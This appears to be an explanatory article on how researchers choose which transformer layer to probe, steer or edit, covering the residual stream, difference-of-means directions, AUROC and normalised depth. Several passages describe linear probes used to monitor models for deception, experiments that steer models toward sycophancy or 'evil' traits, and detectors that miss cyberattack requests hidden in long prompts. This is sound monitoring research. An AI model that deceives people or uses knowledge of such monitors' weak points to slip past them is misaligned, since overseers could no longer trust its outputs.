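# How to choose which layer to probe, steer or edit in a language model

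## What a layer is, and what it means to probe, steer or edit one

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar processing steps called layers. A small model may have 26 layers and a large one 80. Researchers who want to know or change what happens inside a model usually work at one or a few layers. They may read a concept off the numbers that a layer produces (probing), add something to those numbers while the model runs (steering), or rewrite some of the layer's stored weights (editing). Each operation requires choosing a layer, and the architecture doesn't determine which one to use.

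### From tokens to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. An embedding matrix then supplies a vector for each token, a list of d numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, d is 2,304. From there on every token position carries its own running vector, and each layer updates that vector in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. The attention block takes in the vectors at the current and all earlier positions, weights them, and moves information from them to the current position. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on the current position alone. Both add their output to the running vector. If h_l is the vector after layer l, then

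h_l = h_(l−1) + block_l(h_(l−1))

where h_0 is the token's embedding and block_l stands for the two steps together. (The notation leaves out that attention also takes the earlier positions as input.) After the last layer, L, the model normalises h_L and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix W_U. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this output map as softmax(W_U LN(h_L)), with LN for the normalisation.

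The running vector is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Blocks read from it by a linear projection and write to it by addition. What they write stays there unless a later layer removes it, and the paper reports hints that some attention heads and neurons do this. So h_l is the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to l have written. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds that the stream is the only channel between layers and positions. Layer 10 can therefore pass information to layer 20 only through the stream, and a change to the stream at layer 10 can affect every computation downstream.

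This is why the same operation can be tried at every layer. The vector always has d entries, so code written for layer 5 runs unchanged at layer 25. It may not do anything useful there, because vectors of the same shape can have different meanings at different layers. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, extracted a direction for the same behaviour at every layer of Llama 2, an open model family from Meta. Directions from neighbouring layers were similar and those from distant layers much less so, although the similarity fell more slowly with distance in the second half of the network.

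The *logit lens* is perhaps the simplest use of this uniformity. It applies the final output map to h_l instead of h_L, which gives a next-token prediction from an intermediate layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, ran it on Gemma-2-2B with five kinds of short completion, such as "Paris is the capital of". The lens never picked the right token at layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The information can still be present at layers where the lens fails. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", a small trained network recovered the answer from layer 5 about 91% of the time. The lens misses it partly because the final normalisation does not fit intermediate states. The tuned lens, which adds a learned correction, gave its first correct readings two to five layers earlier but did not close the gap with the trained network.

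### The three operations

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier on one layer's activations. Its score is

w · h_l + b

where w is a vector of d weights and b an offset. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary in activation space, and w is the direction at right angles to it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calls this the "truth direction" when the classes are true and false statements. Probing leaves the model as it was.

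Steering replaces the state with

h_l + α v_l

where v_l is the *steering vector* and α the *steering coefficient*. All later layers then compute from the altered state. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and asked Llama 2 7B Chat about eating only dessert for all meals. With the vector added at layer 13 and α = 2 the model called it a great idea. With α = −2 it recommended against it.

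*Knowledge editing* changes a weight matrix in layer l:

W_l → W_l + ΔW

Edits often target the feed-forward block, which computes g(x W_in) W_out from its input x, where g is a simple non-linear function. Ferrando and colleagues describe how this formula can be read as a memory, in which W_in holds patterns to match and W_out holds what to write when a pattern matches. If an editor adds ΔW to W_out, the block's output changes by g(x W_in) ΔW, which depends on the input. In principle, an edit can therefore have a large effect on text about one fact and almost none on other text, whereas a steering vector adds the same change to every text. The edit also persists until someone reverses it. One way to choose the layer l for an edit is causal tracing, which corrupts an input and restores activations one place at a time.

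Probing and steering make up much of *representation engineering*, which reads and controls concepts through directions in activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Representation Engineering* as a top-down alternative to explaining a network neuron by neuron. They warn that what works for reading may not work for control. For example, they compared several directions for "utility", roughly how good a described situation is, in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The direction from logistic regression classified the situations most accurately, but adding or subtracting it barely changed what the model wrote.

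### Honest and deceptive answers as an example

A *contrastive pair* is two inputs that differ in a concept, such as deception, and in as little else as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built such pairs from 306 true facts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers. The opening instruction tells the model that it is an honest assistant in one input and a deceptive assistant in the other. In both inputs, a user then asks for a fact, and the reply begins with the same words, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Bajwa and Poesio cut off the last five words of the sentence so that it could still end truthfully or not. They recorded activations only on the reply. If they had included the instruction, the probe could have succeeded by detecting the word "deceptive".

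Now take the activations at layer l and average them over the deceptive examples (μ⁺) and over the honest ones (μ⁻). The *difference-of-means direction* is

v_l = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Anything the two members of a pair share cancels out. Researchers can project new activations onto the same vector to use it as a probe, or add α times the vector to activations to steer the model. Setting α = 1 moves the average honest activation exactly onto the average deceptive one, which makes it a natural unit of steering strength.

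Logistic regression instead adjusts w and b until the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels, and the resulting w can point in a different direction from the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another, not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression tilts w to keep the unrelated feature from interfering. This helps it classify, but w no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means does not tilt, and in their experiments it classified about as well while having more effect on the model's outputs.

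*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) also supports the mean difference. It proves that adding the mean difference to the activations of the negative examples brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This theorem concerns distances between activations, and does not by itself establish that the model's behaviour will change, or at which layer to intervene.

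### Scoring a probe

The usual score for a detector is *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. An AUROC is hard to interpret unless you know which examples it was computed on. *Held-out* examples come from the same source as the training data but were not used to train the probe, while *out-of-distribution* examples come from a different source.

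In Bajwa and Poesio's deception experiments, perfect held-out scores did not predict how well probes would work on other datasets. Three of their five probes scored 1.000 on held-out facts. The best probe scored 0.992 on AI Liar, where, as in training, both replies in a pair are identical and only the context makes one deceptive. No probe scored above 0.706 on Roleplaying, where the honest and deceptive replies themselves differ.

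AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at a strict alarm threshold. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, with 95–99% of deceptive responses caught at a threshold that raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat. They judged their detectors promising but not yet a robust defence. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by tool-using AI agents, reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.979, which is within that range. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, but only 18.9% at 1%. The models and data differ, so these results don't show which probe is better, but someone comparing layers by AUROC alone could miss a difference this large in detection rate.

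### What the word "layer" leaves open

"We steered at layer 13" is an incomplete description, partly because a layer contains several places to intervene. Im and Li tried four in Llama 2 7B Chat: the attention output before and after it is added to the residual stream, and the MLP output before and after it is added. Steering tended to work best on the full residual stream after the MLP output was added. Most of the work discussed here uses that point or one close to it, though *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) places its vector just before the MLP output is added.

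Papers also number layers differently. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* numbers the blocks from 1 to L, while *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) numbers 32 layers from 0 to 31, so layer 13 is the thirteenth block in the first paper and the fourteenth in the second. Often this will not matter, since Panickssery and colleagues found that the layers next to their best one also steered well. But in the same model they also saw examples of refusal and compliance separate suddenly between layers 9 and 10, where an off-by-one error could make a clear result disappear.

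Comparing models of different sizes requires *normalised depth*, the layer's index divided by the number of layers. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) gives layer 15 as the best for steering Llama 3 8B and layer 29 for the 70B version. The models have 32 and 80 layers, so the normalised depths are 0.47 and 0.36, and the larger model peaks earlier relative to its depth. This fraction is not always calculated the same way. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives the best layers of Alibaba's 28-layer Qwen2.5 as 17 to 19, at depths of 0.63 to 0.70. Those depths fit division by 27, the index of the last layer when counting starts at 0, whereas dividing by 28 gives 0.61 to 0.68.

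Token position also matters, and the layers that work can depend on it. Zou and colleagues could read utility accurately from the word "happiness" in their prompt at middle layers, and from the prompt's last token at middle and later layers. Marks and Tegmark read truth from the full stop at the end of a statement. When they used the final word instead, the activations sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false. Steering studies also use different positions. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at every position after the user's prompt, while *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* steers only at the last position of each generation step.

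A vector's source layer, where it is extracted, and its target layer, where it is added, are usually the same but can differ. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats a direction found at one layer as a direction in the whole residual stream. Panickssery and colleagues tested something like this by adding their layer-13 vector at other layers. It still worked, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Since the vector was the same throughout, the drop must come from where it was added. They suggest that by that layer the model has already used the relevant information.

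### The middle as a default

Many researchers pick a layer near the middle, which Billa calls the standard heuristic. Some results support this. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the strongest effects at layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. Zou and colleagues built their lie detector from the middle 20 layers, which gave the best readings. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the best steering layers of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral are all between 35% and 52% of the way through the model.

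Qwen2.5, in the same study, does not fit this pattern. Neither do two small models that Billa tried to steer from "London" to "Paris" in factual completions. Steering at the middle layer had no effect on either model, while steering at a later layer (22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B) redirected the answer. Much of the early evidence for the middle comes from Llama models and from behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, so the default may partly reflect which models and behaviours people tested. Whether it is justified in other cases depends on why effects would peak near the middle.

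## Why effects often peak near the middle, and when they do not

Claims about a "peak" mix two measurements, probe accuracy and steering effect, whose curves over the layers can differ in shape. Most explanations of middle peaks apply to only one of them. Explanations based on the quality of representations apply to probe accuracy, while those based on the number of remaining layers or the size of the residual stream apply to steering effect. The idea that models process text in stages is relevant to both.

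If a property rises and falls with probe accuracy across layers, that is weak evidence that one causes the other. Many quantities in a network change gradually with depth, so two curves over 24 or 32 layers can match even when neither affects the other. Experiments that delete a layer, erase a token's state or add a vector give better evidence of cause, but only about the thing they alter.

### Compression and the quality of representations

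The broadest evidence that middle layers are easy to read comes from text embeddings, vectors that represent a whole text for purposes such as classification and clustering. People usually take them from the last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) scored embeddings from every layer on 32 benchmark tasks. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around mid-depth. This held for Pythia and Llama 3, which are next-token predictors, for BERT, which reads text in both directions and fills in missing words, and for Mamba, which is not a transformer. Comparing the best of many layers with only the last one slightly favours the middle, but that seems unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

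Skean and colleagues explain the result by compression: middle layers discard low-level noise and keep the information that tasks need. To measure it, they stack the token vectors of a prompt as the rows of a matrix Z and compute the eigenvalues λ_i of ZZᵀ. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p_i, and the entropy is

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

If all the token vectors lie along one line, one share is 1 and S is 0. If they spread evenly over r perpendicular directions, S is log r. Low entropy therefore means strong compression. A second family of metrics measures curvature, the average angle by which the path through successive token vectors turns. A third measures invariance, which is whether slightly corrupted copies of a text, for example with some characters swapped, still get similar representations.

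In Pythia the entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, especially in larger models. All the metrics correlated strongly with task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M, but that model has only 24 layers, so the correlation is based on few points. The compression account fits BERT and Mamba poorly, because both have intermediate layers that outperform the last even though BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's is fairly flat.

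Skean and colleagues suspect that next-token training produces the mid-network bottleneck, and they looked for it in five image models. Accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer in the four models with other training objectives, but it peaked in the middle in AIM, which predicts image patches one after another. This is evidence that the training objective matters, but it comes from only one such image model, and next-token training doesn't explain BERT's good intermediate layers.

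*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) has since used an intervention to trace the entropy dip to the marker token that opens a text. Within the first few layers, the norm (length) of this token's vector grows to thousands of times its usual size. Let M be its squared norm, R the sum of the squared norms of all other tokens, and c = M/R. The paper proves that a single direction must hold at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared norm. At c = 99 that is 99%, so the entropy is close to zero almost regardless of what the other tokens contain.

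They tested this on Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP writes at the opening token. The token's norm stayed within a factor of two of the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. So the cause of the dip is well established, at least in the models tested. The dip comes largely from one token with no content of its own, which is a reason to doubt that it measures how well the middle layers have distilled meaning. They tracked entropy, attention and norms, but did not test whether concepts become harder to read once the dip is gone.

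The same study trained linear probes at every layer, and they did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the model. It also used the logit lens to answer the same multiple-choice questions from intermediate layers. The accuracy of those answers barely improved until 40–60% depth and then rose towards the end. The information a classifier needs is therefore most accessible well before the model can turn it into the right next token. Compression doesn't show which layer within that range to use, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that it lasts from roughly 20% to 85% depth.

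Other measurements suggest that "compression" is a poor name for what happens. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of representations, rises to a peak in the intermediate layers. The peak is absent from untrained models and shrinks on random text. It falls near the point where probes for syntax and meaning go from doing poorly to doing fairly well. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well its activations predict brain responses to language. Both findings are correlational. They may well be compatible with the entropy dip, since one token with enormous activations can dominate the entropy of a prompt while the differences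 between texts become richer.

### Stages of processing

Another explanation starts from what the layers do. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose four stages:

- **Detokenization.** Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
- **Feature engineering.** The next layers build up features of the text, such as its sentiment, but make little progress towards a next-token prediction.
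- **Prediction ensembling.** From about the halfway point, many components each push towards plausible next tokens.
- **Residual sharpening.** The last layers suppress features and candidate tokens that would add noise to the prediction.

If this is right, it would explain why effects often peak near the middle. Before feature engineering, the model has not yet computed the concept, so there is little to read or steer. Once prediction ensembling begins, the model is already converting the concept into a preference for particular words. Lad and colleagues note that earlier steering and patching experiments on sentiment, truth and simple functions were most effective in feature-engineering layers.

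Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting or swapping the first layer wrecked the predictions, and swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia. The models were robust to changes elsewhere, and across the interventions they kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. This is good evidence that the two ends of the network do specialised work. The evidence for the boundaries in between is mostly observational. For example, attention to the previous five tokens is strongest in early layers, and neurons that promote particular next tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% depth. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that averages over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

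A layer's importance under deletion is a bad guide to where to add a steering vector. Deletion does the least damage in the middle layers, which is also where steering often works best. These results are compatible because deletion measures how much the model's output depends on what one layer adds to the residual stream, whereas steering depends on how the remaining layers respond to a change in that stream.

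Later work supports parts of the scheme. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used causal interventions to locate detokenization, and found it mainly in the early layers of every architecture tested. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts provide the best evidence for the second half. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. These contributions changed a great deal when the skipped layer was in the first half and much less when it was in the second, though skipping a second-half layer affected the final prediction about as much. Late layers thus seem to adjust the current prediction fairly independently of each other, as prediction ensembling would imply. Most of these experiments used ten grade-school maths problems, which are a narrow sample of what a model does.

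It is less certain whether the stages explain steering. *Steering by Influence* (2026) scored how strongly training examples bear on a concept at each layer, and the scores were concentrated in the middle layers. It proposes that steering these layers more strongly would disrupt the model less, because this would leave alone the early processing that interprets tokens and the late processing that reconstructs them. This is a hypothesis for future work, and the scores alone do not test it.

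### Time left to act

If a concept affects the output through several steps of computation, a vector added near the end comes too late to affect most of them. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives this as a reason for steering at layer 40, in the middle of the range where its probe is accurate, which leaves half the network to process the change.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Line of Sight* that steering image tokens in LLaVA-Next 7B worked better at earlier layers than at later ones. The model converts an image into a series of these tokens and processes them alongside the text. The researchers made 50 difference-of-means vectors, each from two randomly chosen classes of image, and added them at all image tokens. A vector succeeded if the model described the original image as if it belonged to the other class. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm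 towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, still outdoors.

Rajaram and colleagues suspected that the late layers no longer used the image tokens, so they tested this by setting the residual stream at those tokens to zero. Doing this in early layers was catastrophic, but after layer 12 it barely affected the coherence of the description. They conclude that the model has moved the image information into the text tokens by then. Probes on the image tokens could still identify the image class throughout the model, so the information remains readable at those tokens after the model has stopped relying on it there.

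One weakness is that the ablation was scored on coherence, which in this study mostly means whether the text is well formed, so a fluent description of the wrong image could in principle score well. But the steering results do measure content, and they support the same conclusion.

Something similar happens with text. In a variant of their skipping experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Layers in the second half had barely any effect, apart from a few near the very top. In another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced a single token's state with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic problem, doing this to any token had an effect until about the middle of the network and minimal effect afterwards. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but the second half again contributed little.

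So how late a vector can be added and still have an effect depends on the token position. A vector added to the tokens of a prompt can affect the output only through attention from later tokens, and in these models most of that attention happens in the first half of the layers. A vector added at the position about to produce a token can still change that token in quite late layers. The late drop in Panickssery and colleagues' transfer test may have a similar cause, although they also steered the positions that produce the response, and those presumably still had some effect on the output in late layers.

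Intervening later can work better when the aim is to fix a particular output rather than start a longer computation, even though fewer layers remain. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) used an intervention that removes the difference between the internal states for two prompts with the same meaning, to make the model answer both alike. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in the log-probability of the answer was 2.49 without intervention. It fell to 1.66 with the intervention a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. The same ordering held across 11 models and four datasets. A plausible reason is that earlier interventions leave more layers that can reintroduce the difference from other positions, where the two prompts still differ. Single-word answers that respond only to late steering may be another case where later intervention works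 better.

### How a prompt's own effect builds up

An instruction in the prompt also changes the model's activations, usually with the intended effect. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treat this as the model steering itself, and measure where it happens. They take a response the model wrote under an instruction such as "be sycophantic" and run it through the model with and without that instruction. The difference between the two runs' activations at layer l is the instruction's accumulated effect up to that layer. To isolate layer l's own contribution, they keep the instructed activations from layer l − 1 but make layer l attend to the uninstructed prompt, then measure how much its output changes.

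They did this for three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In eight of the nine combinations, the layer used for single-layer steering was either the last layer with a high local contribution or the one right after it. The accumulated effect also starts to level off around there, presumably relative to the size of the activations, since in absolute terms it keeps growing towards the output. A natural interpretation is that the model has finished incorporating the instruction by the good steering layer, so one vector can replace everything the prompt would have contributed, while most of the later layers can still use it.

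This match is suggestive, but nobody has yet moved the point where a prompt's effect levels off and checked whether the best steering layer moves with it. The patterns were nearly identical across traits, so the nine cases are closer to three independent ones. The steering layers for two of the models came from earlier experiments by other researchers. Those researchers had not tested the third model, Llama-3.2-3B, for which Heyman and Vandeputte used layer 16.

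In the same measurements, layers that add almost nothing alternate with layers that add a lot, so the effect does not rise smoothly to a middle peak. The effect is also much stronger at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards or away from the trait than at other tokens. Ordinary steering adds the vector with equal strength at every token, despite these differences.

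Later layers partly correct the mismatch. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the distance between the steered activations and those an instruction would produce, and divided it by the size of the instruction's effect. A score of 1 means that the steered activations are as far from the instructed ones as the unsteered activations are. Single-layer steering pushed the score above 1 at the layer of intervention, but the score dropped below 1 in later layers. Later layers can therefore pull an unnatural state back towards one that the model would normally produce, but few layers remain to do this when the vector is added close to the output.

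### The growing residual stream

The last explanation is that a steering vector of fixed length tends to have less influence at later layers. Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream's norm tends to grow with depth. Each block also normalises the stream before reading it, so the vector's influence depends on its length relative to the stream. As an idealised example, suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already there. After l layers the stream has length √l, so a steering vector of length 1 is half as long as the stream at layer 4 but only a fifth as long at layer 25.

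Real models show this growth. Csordás and colleagues explain that at the start of training all blocks write outputs of about the same expected size, so later ones have less effect on the stream's direction. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most developers use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) also argues that weak late layers are a structural consequence of norm growth.

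However, the growth is not always gradual. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that extremely large activations emerge abruptly within a single layer. Because these affect only a few tokens, such as the opening marker, an average norm over all tokens can be very misleading about how strong a vector is at the tokens being steered.

More basically, the size explanation applies only to a vector of fixed length, such as one scaled to length 1 or carried over from an earlier layer. A difference of means extracted at a late layer is often longer, because differences between activations grow along with the residual stream. The growing absolute effect of prompts in Heyman and Vandeputte's data is an example. If the vector and the stream grow at about the same rate, the size explanation predicts no late decline.

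In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct data on how the difficulty of steering varies with depth. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. For each feature, they searched for the smallest coefficient, up to 20, that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 prompts. The table shows the share of features for which no tested coefficient was enough. It omits a second Gemma-2-2B run at layer 20 with a larger autoencoder, which gave nearly the same result, and a Qwen3 model tested at only one depth.

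| Model | Layer | Depth | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 77% | 12 of 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 85% | 27 of 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 92% | no usable result: incoherent output |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 48% | 2 of 75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 86% | 46 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 47% | 0 of 300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 72% | 0 of 300 |

Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse at 92% depth to steering too strongly, rather than to the vector losing its effect. Their method scales the push by the norm of the residual stream, which was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22. The same nominal coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard, and the text became incoherent. Because the strength was poorly calibrated, the result is only weak evidence about whether a well-chosen coefficient would have worked.

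At 86% depth in the 9B model, by contrast, nearly half the features stayed below the threshold. If the push was scaled to the norm there too, the growth of the stream can't be the whole reason, and a shortage of remaining layers becomes a better candidate. The features still had an effect, since refusal rates dropped substantially when the researchers pushed hard in the opposite direction. Their keyword-based measure of refusal also missed many refusals, and it agreed with an independent judge only half the time at the highest coefficient, where garbled output counts as a failure to refuse. These measurement errors may account for some of the apparent resistance at this depth.

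Khan and colleagues ran interventions, but they varied the layer, the features and the steering strength at the same time. Isolating the effect of size would require keeping the vector's length at a constant fraction of the residual stream's norm and varying only the layer. They also tested no layer earlier than 47% depth, so their data can show that steering very late layers harms performance, but not that steering middle layers works better than steering early ones.

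### A region that moves

Together, the better-supported mechanisms predict a range of layers rather than a particular layer. The range starts where the model has computed the concept and ends where too little of the remaining computation uses it. For many behaviours that unfold over a whole response, this range includes the middle layers. The architecture does not require this, and both ends of the range can move.

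The peak layer varies between models, though perhaps not arbitrarily. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of a shallower Qwen model to those of a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to spread the same computation over more layers, so relative depth is a sensible way to carry a first guess from one model size to another. It is still only a guess, since the best depth for steering differs between Llama 3 8B and 70B.

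The last layer at which an intervention still has an effect can vary widely with token position, even within one model. In LLaVA-Next, image tokens stop affecting the answer after layer 12, though the text tokens that have absorbed their content continue to determine it. The effect of steering only image tokens would therefore peak early, and there is no reason to expect the effect of steering response tokens to peak at the same layer.

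*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) studied steering along a single direction and found that the layers where it works are "highly concept-dependent". Many earlier studies used the same layer, or the same few layers, for every concept. Steering at a fixed layer can look unreliable for a concept that responds strongly at another layer, so a failure at the middle layer is weak evidence that a concept cannot be steered.

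## Choosing a layer for a linear probe

Researchers can store the activations of every layer in one pass over a set of labelled texts. Fitting a probe to each layer then takes little computation, so trying every layer is usually practical. The difficulties are mostly statistical, because many layers score almost the same and the highest score in a sweep tends to be higher than the same layer would get on new texts.

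### The procedure

The choice of token positions comes before the choice of layer, because it determines which vectors the layers are compared on. For example, Bajwa and Poesio read activations only from the reply in their deception data. For high-stakes conversations (those where an error could do serious harm), they read activations from all the text except the chat template's formatting tokens, which were the same in both classes and made up 53% of each training example.

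If the probe reads several tokens, it also needs a rule for combining them, and a bad rule can hurt the probe more than a bad layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted a direction at the last token of each text. Scoring new texts at the last token beat taking the highest score over all tokens in every combination of three models and two concepts, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that last-token probes did consistently badly at detecting high-stakes conversations, and that the best probes used every token. The stakes of a conversation can depend on any part of it, whereas a model can often work out whether a short answer is true by the time it reaches the last token.

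The next step is to sweep the layers with a probe that takes little compute to fit. Bajwa and Poesio used the difference-of-means direction, which needs only two averages, and plotted a logistic regression curve alongside it as a check. The best layer for one kind of probe may not be the best for another, so it seems worth fitting the final kind of probe at a few of the top-scoring layers.

A full sweep can take a lot of compute when the labels depend on the layer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning, copied each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labeled it by whether the answer was correct. Each label required a separate run and applied to only one layer, so they tested just three late layers.

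The sweep should use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, the researcher divides the examples into five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until each part has been scored. Both members of a contrastive pair must go in the same part. If the deceptive version of a sentence about Pluto is in the training data and the honest version is in the test data, a probe that has partly memorised "Pluto means deceptive" will get the honest version wrong, and the layer will look worse than it is. When related examples share a label, splitting them makes the layer look better than it is. Mehrafarin and Konstas had many states from each chain of reasoning, so they kept all the states for a question together.

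The researcher then picks the layer using only training or validation data, and tests that one layer on data of a different kind. McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by five-fold cross-validation on synthetic texts written by GPT-4o, and tested on other datasets, including real conversations and medical texts. Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes scored 0.20 to 0.28 AUROC lower on real conversations than on synthetic prompts.

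*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop for probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. The probes used one fixed layer, so this result doesn't show which layer is best, but a layer sweep on short prompts would not have revealed the problem.

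### Plateaus, and why people take the earliest layer

Sadeghi and Becker probed three models at ten depths for truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model can answer a factual question. The factual questions came from PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects. Each model answered every question six times, and they labelled each question by whether any of that model's answers was correct. The probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table gives the AUROC at seven of the ten depths.

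| Depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.782 | 0.764 | 0.650 |
| 1/4 | 0.888 | 0.918 | 0.885 |
| 3/8 | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| 1/2 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.937 |
| 5/8 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.928 |
| 3/4 | 0.917 | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| 7/8 | 0.921 | 0.943 | 0.915 |

From 3/8 of the depth upward, AUROC stays within 0.01 of its maximum in Llama and Qwen and within 0.03 in Gemma. For the other two concepts, it varies by at most 0.04 over the same range. Sadeghi and Becker chose their layer in advance, at about 0.44 of the depth, and its AUROC was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and concept. The 95% intervals for the two layers always overlapped, but this doesn't rule out a real difference, because both layers were scored on the same examples and a paired comparison could detect smaller differences. Still, a difference of 0.006 would rarely matter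 in practice.

One would expect plateaus like this because what a layer writes into the residual stream tends to stay there. The sweep also fits a new probe at each layer, so the concept's direction can change between layers without lowering the score. In image classifiers, however, Alain and Bengio (2016) found in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that classes became steadily easier to separate up to the last layer. They attribute this to training, which forces the last layer to separate those classes. A language model's last layer has to predict the next token, so there is no similar reason for a deception probe to keep improving.

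When several layers tie, many researchers take the earliest. Bajwa and Poesio chose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, which for deception was layer 12, on a plateau from layer 11 to layer 20. The earliest layer isn't necessarily a better detector, but the rule is easy to reproduce and leaves more layers in which to act on what the probe finds. A monitor could also, in principle, raise an alarm before the model has finished its computation.

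The rule also depends on what counts as a tie. If only exact ties count, a tiny random difference can move the choice by several layers. One remedy is to treat every layer within one standard error of the best as tied, as Sadeghi and Becker do to define a plateau when comparing directions.

### When depth matters

A probe placed at a layer before the accuracy plateau can fail completely. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was near 50% in early layers, peaked in the middle layers and declined slightly in the late ones.

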